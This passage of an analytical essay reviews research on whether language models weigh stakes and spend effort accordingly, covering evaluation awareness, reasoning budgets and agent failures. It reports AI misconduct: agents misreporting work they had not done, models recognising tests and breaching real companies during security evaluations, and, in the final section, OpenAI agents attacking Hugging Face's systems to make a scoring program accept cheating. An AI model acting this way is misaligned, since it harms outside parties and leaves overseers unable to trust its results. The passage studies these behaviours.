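A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) tested whether a model uses information about stakes by changing its internal activity. The study found a pattern of activity that distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes questions. Adding this pattern while the model answered trivial questions, such as whether to go for a walk or do some stretching, made its answers more hesitant and cautious. Subtracting it during serious questions made the answers more confident and directive. So at least the tone of an answer depends on something like a sense of the stakes, and that sense can be wrong in either direction. Neither study helps with the mushroom example, because both deal with stakes that are apparent from the text.

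### Which problems people find interesting

Much of the value of answering an idle question comes from the asker's interest in it. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models can judge how interesting people find mathematics problems. The researchers asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate problems from American school contests, and variants of them, for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. Twelve models rated the same 18 problems, 20 times each. The ratings were collected as in a questionnaire, not during conversations about mathematics.

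The models' mean ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's mean ratings. When Mishra and colleagues split the people into two halves, one half's ratings accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's mean ratings about as well as other people's ratings did.

The models did much worse at capturing how people differ. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 20, the other half rates it 80, and a model rates it 50 every time. The model matches the group's average but misses the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues measured the average distance a model's ratings would have to move to match the people's, which in this example is 30 points. By this measure, two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was 12.4 points from the people, while the far more capable GPT-5 and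 o3 were 21.2 and 21.9 points away. The pooled ratings of o3 and three Mistral models were 9.1 points away.

This counts against the idea that general ability brings a better sense of what people care about, though the sample of problems is small. A system also should not assume that each person who asks about a theorem has the average level of interest in it, because it would then misjudge both enthusiasts and people making small talk.

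Interest was also more closely tied to difficulty in the models' ratings than in people's. Difficulty accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in interest within one person's ratings, and for 90 per cent or more in reasoning models. This resembles the confusion of importance with difficulty in the peanut example. Again the more capable models were not better, since the only two models below 80 per cent were Llama 4 Scout and Mistral 7B.

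Mishra and colleagues then asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various features, such as a simple and elegant statement, are in making a problem interesting. The competitors used the whole scale from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave the same one or two answers even across 50 attempts. On new problems that models had written, the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings, which was not clearly different from zero. The earlier agreement may therefore depend partly on how familiar the kind of problem was.

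### Which research will succeed

A system that allocates effort to research would need to predict which questions will prove valuable. No recent experiment has tested predictions like Hardy's mistaken one about number theory, because the results would take decades to arrive. Researchers have instead tested predictions they can check within months or a few years, mostly about AI research.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a system could predict which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 such pairs, with a program that looks up papers. The 1,585 test pairs were published after the underlying model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the results. On ideas about language processing, the system chose correctly 64.4 per cent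 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and clearly beat the human experts, of whom the study recruited 25 in all. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes using smaller models in this way to shortlist ideas before anyone spends time testing them.

Beating experts at this is impressive, since experienced researchers find it hard to tell which ideas will work. But the system only predicts which method will score higher on a benchmark somebody has already chosen, without judging whether that benchmark measures anything people need. One method can easily beat another on a problem that hardly matters.

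Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, came closer to testing whether models can tell which questions a field considers worth pursuing. They gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date and asked for at most five research ideas, which another model compared with later papers. They did this 624 times across 52 topics. Two models from the Qwen2.5 series scored higher than GPT-4.1, and the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. The Qwen2.5 models also made broader forecasts, which are easier to match with some later paper. The researchers could not determine how much of the lead this explained, so the comparison does not show that the newer model has worse judgement. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what researchers will work on, which depends on fashion as well as importance.

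### Telling a test from the real thing

A system also has to judge whether a situation is real. A message about a child and a mushroom might come from a frightened parent or from a researcher testing the system, and only the parent needs help. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it by showing models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, the model answered up to five questions with two possible answers, such as whether the user had a genuine need or was assessing the model. One of the 20 questions they drew on is about stakes, and asks whether a slightly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. The score for a transcript is

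score = number of answers that indicate a test / number of questions

so it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. Among the studies of recognition from 2025 and 2026, this is the clearest case of newer models judging the same material better.

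This measure compares rankings, so it doesn't show how often a model makes each kind of mistake. In a separate part of the study, six models judged transcripts of real coding sessions using two questions. In about half of their answers, they judged the session to be a test, though the questions mention testing, which may have influenced the answers. Mistaking a real request for a test is still more dangerous than the reverse, which wastes some effort, because a system that takes a real parent for a tester may neglect a real child.

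The judgements also depended on things that have no bearing on whether a user is real. All the models rated sessions with Claude models as more lifelike than sessions with others, and which model appeared in the transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The wording of the question also mattered. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered one question by saying that the transcript came from a test, and another by saying that its purpose was to get a practical task done.

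Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what models notice, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. They could not check whether the models answered honestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoided both problems by using probes, which could distinguish tests from real use by the internal activity of all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 on the same kind of measure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that a model can encounter real organisations' systems during a test. Paganini reported in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) that the three Claude models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

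Evaluation awareness also makes the triage results harder to interpret. Few worried patients write messages with exact laboratory values and four lettered options, as an exam question would. A model that recognises the format may choose the option it predicts the examiner would mark correct. Its rating would then be weaker evidence of what it would tell a patient. This problem is likely to grow as models get better at recognising tests.

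## Do current systems spend effort according to what is at stake?

A system can rate a message as urgent with a single letter, but responding to the urgency takes work. For language models, researchers can measure part of that work by counting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Each one takes computing time, so the length of the reasoning is a rough measure of effort. The token count leaves out side effects on other people, which matter more for agents, systems that act through tools such as a code editor or a browser.

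### How training sets effort

After each token, a reasoning model either writes another or stops and answers, and training shapes that choice. In the simplest kind of training, the model attempts a large number of problems whose answers a program can check. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Training then makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely in future. Some developers also charge for computation, so that

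reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − charge × tokens

Neither version has a term for what the answer is worth to anybody. An invented example shows what this does to effort. It uses the curve from the earlier formula for the best effort, but a unit of work is now k thousand tokens, so a larger k means a harder problem. A solution counts w points, a thousand tokens cost 0.01 points, and the model thinks for t thousand tokens:

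expected reward = w × (1 − e^(−t/k)) − 0.01t

The best t is k × ln(100w/k), or zero if that is negative.

| Difficulty (k) | Best effort if a solution counts 1 point | Best effort if it counts 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 tokens | 9,200 tokens |
| 10 | 23,000 tokens | 69,000 tokens |
| 50 | 35,000 tokens | 265,000 tokens |
| 100 | 0 tokens | 461,000 tokens |

If every training problem counts one point, the model can learn only the effort levels in the middle column. Its effort should rise with difficulty, then drop to zero once the penalty for further thinking exceeds the gain. Training doesn't reward it for thinking longer about a bridge than about an equally hard crossword. The last row shows the worst case, where the model gives up immediately on a problem that would warrant 461,000 tokens if it counted a hundred points. Removing the penalty doesn't make effort depend on importance,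 because the model should then think for as long as thinking helps, however important the question is.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) derives the same rise and fall for a fixed budget divided among problems that a model either solves or fails. The best division gives nothing to problems that are hopeless at that budget, and gives harder problems more only when the budget is large compared with the difficulty. Difficulty also affects which problems a model is trained on, since some training methods drop those it always or never solves. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for importance by weighting each error by its consequences. When all the weights are equal, its objective reduces to ordinary average accuracy.

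This argument shows that such a reward doesn't train a model to spend more effort on important problems. A trained model might still do so for other reasons. Models first learn from text written by people, who often write longer and more carefully about serious matters. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and a rater may mark down a hasty reply to a worried parent more than one to a hobbyist. Developers could also give some training problems more points than others. So it takes experiments to find out what models do.

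### Difficulty, settings and pleas

Current systems do spend more effort on harder questions. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, found that in essentially every model, the number of tokens used grows roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) studied content moderation decisions that had no correct answer and whose difficulty the researchers had set in advance. The researchers acknowledged that models might reason longer on hard cases partly because their training paired harder problems with longer worked examples.

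Models are worse at giving up on problems they are unlikely to solve. In *OckBench* (2025), nine OpenAI reasoning settings generally used more tokens on problems with lower success rates. On problems they rarely solved, the number of tokens varied widely and was often large, whereas the best policy in the table would reduce it to zero. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5 per cent right, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5 per cent right.

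Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, and some services use a router, a program that chooses which model handles a request or how hard it works. Routers mostly go by difficulty, the model's uncertainty or how much extra computing seems likely to help. A user who knows that a question is critical can choose the high setting, but it doesn't always help. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on tasks that involve operating a computer. Raising the effort from low to high improved the results of five models, made no clear difference to four and harmed those of one, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its score fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent because it got stuck in loops until it ran out of steps. The user also has to judge how important the question is, and a parent with a sick child is unlikely to look for the setting.

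Users have also tried telling the model that the answer matters. In 2023, researchers reported that language models gave better answers when the prompt ended with a remark such as "This is very important to my career". The trick became popular, but when researchers at the Wharton School retested prompts of this kind on newer models in 2025, including offers of money and threats, they generally found no significant effect on average scores. These experiments rightly kept the question the same and changed only the claimed stakes, but they measured the quality of the answers rather than the effort spent on them. A model may give a better answer without doing more work, simply because a claim of importance makes the prompt resemble text in which people answered carefully.

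### The same questions at different prices

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, measured effort directly. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each model saw every problem and its point value at the start, had one token budget for the whole exam, and had to score as many points as it could. It could change the order, skip problems and come back to them. In one version, each problem had a random value from 1 to 15 points, unrelated to its difficulty or its position in the exam.

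The table gives the average correlation between the number of tokens a problem received and each of three factors that might have influenced that number. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the problems by tokens gives the same order as ranking them by that factor, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Possible guide to effort | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
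| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

A problem's point value had almost no effect on how much effort the models spent on it. They mostly worked through the problems in order and spent less effort on later ones, especially in long exams. Difficulty mattered less as the budget got tighter. Fan and colleagues took this as a sign that the models spend more effort on hard problems because they keep going once they have started, rather than because they decide in advance that those problems deserve more.

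Some of the problems with the most points take too many tokens to be good choices, so Fan and colleagues also ranked the problems by points per token, using each model's own record when it worked on every problem separately. In one set of ten-problem exams, the problems the models chose to work on overlapped with the best choices by 59 per cent, which is what chance would give, and with the earliest problems by 76 per cent. About a third of tokens went to problems that the same model had got wrong even with a far larger budget.

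Working through the problems in the order given lowered scores when that order was unhelpful. In a version where the easiest problems carried the most points, the two strongest models, both from DeepSeek's V4 series, scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when the hard problems came first than when the easy ones did, although they could have skipped ahead. Asking models to plan their budget helped them reach more problems. In the 20-problem exams, it raised the share of problems on which the five smaller models did serious work from 40 to 54 per cent. But the correlation between their effort and the point values fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so they spread their effort more evenly without matching it any better to what each problem was worth.

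The experiment varies value while holding difficulty fixed, but exam points are a weak form of importance. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of how models play a simple game for stated payoffs, notes that it is debatable whether a model treats such a task as hypothetical or real. The difference matters for people, who become more cautious in lottery experiments as real prizes grow but not as imaginary ones do. A model might therefore ignore points and still take a poisoned child seriously. However, the models were explicitly told to maximise the score, and they could do so without believing that anything real was at stake. A stronger doubt is that none of the best commercial models of late 2026 took the exam, so the result may not apply to them.

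### Bugs with different consequences

He and colleagues studied a more realistic kind of importance, using 300 reports of real software faults from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test in which a system has to write the repair. A language model that could see the correct repair rated how much harm a wrong one would do. A formatting error counted as low, a contained malfunction as medium, and silent data corruption or a security hole as high. These ratings had almost no relation to difficulty, so if a model thought longer about the high-consequence faults, difficulty would not explain it.

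Of the five reasoning models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned 20.5 per cent longer about high-consequence faults than about low-consequence ones, and OpenAI's o4-mini 31.4 per cent longer. Qwen3-8B showed no relation between consequences and length of reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reached its token limit on 99.3 per cent of tasks and DeepSeek-R1 on 54 per cent, so the length of their reasoning had little or no room to vary.

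He and colleagues called this weak and inadequate. The result is harder to judge than they suggest, because the best amount of effort grows slowly with importance. On the easiest problem in the invented example, thinking 20.5 per cent longer would be right if the problem were about two and a half times as important, and 31.4 per cent longer if it were about four times as important. Corrupted data can take weeks to recover, while a mistake in the documentation confuses someone briefly, so the real ratio of importance is probably much larger. Still, both models adjusted their effort in the right direction.

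Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shows the difference between recognising importance and acting on it. When He and colleagues asked it to rate the consequences from the fault report alone, it put 23 of the 44 high-consequence faults in the top class and the other 21 in the middle one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and much older model, put 39 of the 44 in the top class. Models could therefore extract much of the information about consequences from the reports when asked, but the length of their reasoning was only weakly related to it.

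The researchers then built a scheduler that uses these ratings to decide which faults get more resources. When the budget allowed a quarter of the faults to go to stronger systems, choosing them at random solved 19.4 per cent of the high-consequence faults, while the scheduler, using the small Qwen model's ratings, solved 51.1 per cent. Overall accuracy was about 18 per cent either way, so the gain came from moving effort to where errors did most harm. Sending the hardest faults to the stronger systems worked worst, because even those systems could not solve many of them.

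A second experiment tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and varied the number of attempts. Eight attempts instead of one raised the share of faults it solved from 14.2 to 37.0 per cent, while a larger thinking budget brought no consistent improvement. This weakens the complaint about the length of reasoning, since longer reasoning might not have made the important repairs succeed. It also suggests that a system with good priorities would try a dangerous repair several times and test the results. The models did not have that option in the first experiment, and someone else had to provide it.

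### Agents that do too much

Agents have more ways to spend effort, and more ways to waste it. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, begin with a two-line change to a personal website, replacing one email icon with another. An agent that had edited the site many times might still spend several minutes rereading the icon library and the structure of the whole project first. They measure this waste as

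redundancy = (actual effort − minimum effort) / minimum effort

where effort is a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read in full. The minimum is the least effort that completes the task with a required reliability. A score of 0 means no waste, and 4 means that the agent spent five times what it needed.

Yin and Feng's largest results come from a simulator with 121 editing tasks and no language model. A scripted policy that read every file before acting had an average redundancy of 12.9. Its redundancy was 22.1 on the simplest tasks and 5.4 on the most complex, though Yin and Feng point out that the difference is partly arithmetic, since nearly the same effort is divided by a smaller minimum on the simplest tasks. Their alternative policy quickly estimates what the task needs, tries the smallest plan that might work and widens its search only if a check fails. It also completed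 every task, with an average redundancy of 0.55.

A real model was much less wasteful. Yin and Feng had GPT-4o make five changes to a published software library. It attempted each change three times under each of three sets of instructions. Even when they told it to read everything first, it opened only one to four of the ten files. Their method used 18 per cent fewer tokens than the thorough instructions and 4 per cent fewer than a standard approach, with no clear difference on the simplest edits. The case study was small and GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

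The measure compares effort with what a task requires, and it can account for importance only through the required reliability. Changing one number may take the same edit on a hobby website as in an infusion pump's dosing software. Checking the pump edit five times would count as waste if both tasks had the same reliability target, and as necessary work if the pump had a stricter one. Yin and Feng's method estimates risk and checks risky edits more heavily, but in their tasks a risky edit is mainly one that affects many files.

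In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 4,367 posts that described an agent failing to carry out a task as the user expected, with 6,623 separate failures among them. In 15.4 per cent of these failures, the agent kept running without making progress. In 9.1 per cent, it used far more resources than the user thought the job warranted, and in 4.5 per cent it stopped too early.

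These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents fail, or even which failures are most common among users, since people post about what annoys or amuses them. Mittal and colleagues checked this by surveying 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the study's 23 kinds of failure. The share of raters who had experienced a failure was essentially unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. But running without progress was common in the survey, where 11 of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it.

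Agents may not over-commit far more often than they neglect tasks, even though the first two categories together are more than five times the third. Another 10.3 per cent of the failures were agents that misreported what they had done, for example by claiming to have updated a file they had not touched. Some of these were cases of neglect that the user discovered later, and users will have missed others. The posts also rarely show how much a task mattered, and an agent stuck in a loop wastes effort whether the job is trivial or vital.

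### Agents that see the obstacle and carry on

In one of the Reddit reports, an agent apologised 64 times and tried and failed to stop itself 294 times. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, studied the same problem by altering ordinary computer tasks so that nobody could properly complete them. In one, the agent had to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed, so the right response was to stop and say why.

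GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks but met the full standard for acting on it in only 26. To meet this demanding standard, the agent had to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task itself and give the correct reason. In some of the other 28 tasks where it identified the obstacle, it may therefore have stopped, but not in the required way. Even so, the agent often failed to act appropriately after identifying that the records did not exist.

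Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control programs to use with the model, without retraining it. When they selected only for correct stopping, success on the tasks used in the search rose from 45.3 to 93.8 per cent. In a parallel search on customer-service tasks, the same selection left correct stopping on new tasks at 25.0 per cent, while the share of possible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59.4 to 28.1 per cent. A system that learns to give up more readily may abandon tasks it could complete without getting any better at stopping when it should. Selecting for both correct stopping and task completion kept completion at 59.4 per cent, but correct stopping on new tasks reached only 31.3 per cent.

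This experiment is about whether a task is possible, and an impossible task can be extremely important. It is relevant here because both failures occur between recognising a fact and acting on it. Bensinger and Soares argued that a system could understand what people want and not act on it. In this experiment, an ordinary commercial model, with no strange final goal that anyone has identified, recognised a decisive fact and often did not act accordingly. The improvement on the search tasks suggests that this gap partly depends on how people set the system up.

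### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious recent case of over-commitment, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. A summary with the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a long joint effort to make that program accept cheating. By human standards, passing the test did not justify attacking another company.

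The agents may have misjudged what was at stake. They might have believed that a great deal depended on passing the test, or that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise and no real people would be harmed. If so, better information would have restrained them. Similar incidents involving Anthropic's models offer some support for this, since the models changed their behaviour once there was evidence that the targets were real.

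Alternatively, the test's importance may have played no part in the agents' choice. Training had rewarded agents for results that a checking program accepts, and these agents may have pursued such a result without weighing how much it mattered to OpenAI or how getting it would affect Hugging Face. If so, telling them the test was minor would not have changed what they did.

The agents' interest in the scoring program favours this second explanation. OpenAI runs a test to learn what its agents can do, and it learns nothing, or something false, if an agent passes by deceiving the scorer. An agent that worked hard because it thought the test mattered to OpenAI should have wanted a genuine result. Chen and colleagues also cite OpenAI's account, in which one agent acknowledged that a proposed step might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. This behaviour looks more like that of Yudkowsky's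 machine with the proof as its final goal than that of his short-sighted machine, although passing may have mattered a great deal given whatever goals the agents had.

Neither point is conclusive. An agent can admit that a step may break the rules and still think it harmless because the setting is artificial. OpenAI also listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the causes, so some of the effort may have come from agents that couldn't tell when further work was futile. Many agents took part, and they may have had different reasons.

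Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same agents the same test in a sealed environment, telling some that it was a throwaway exercise and others that lives depended on the result, and comparing how far each group went. If the groups behaved alike even when the agents could correctly say how much was at stake, the stakes would not be guiding their effort. Fan and colleagues did something similar with exam points, but no published study seems to have used stakes that a person would recognise as real.
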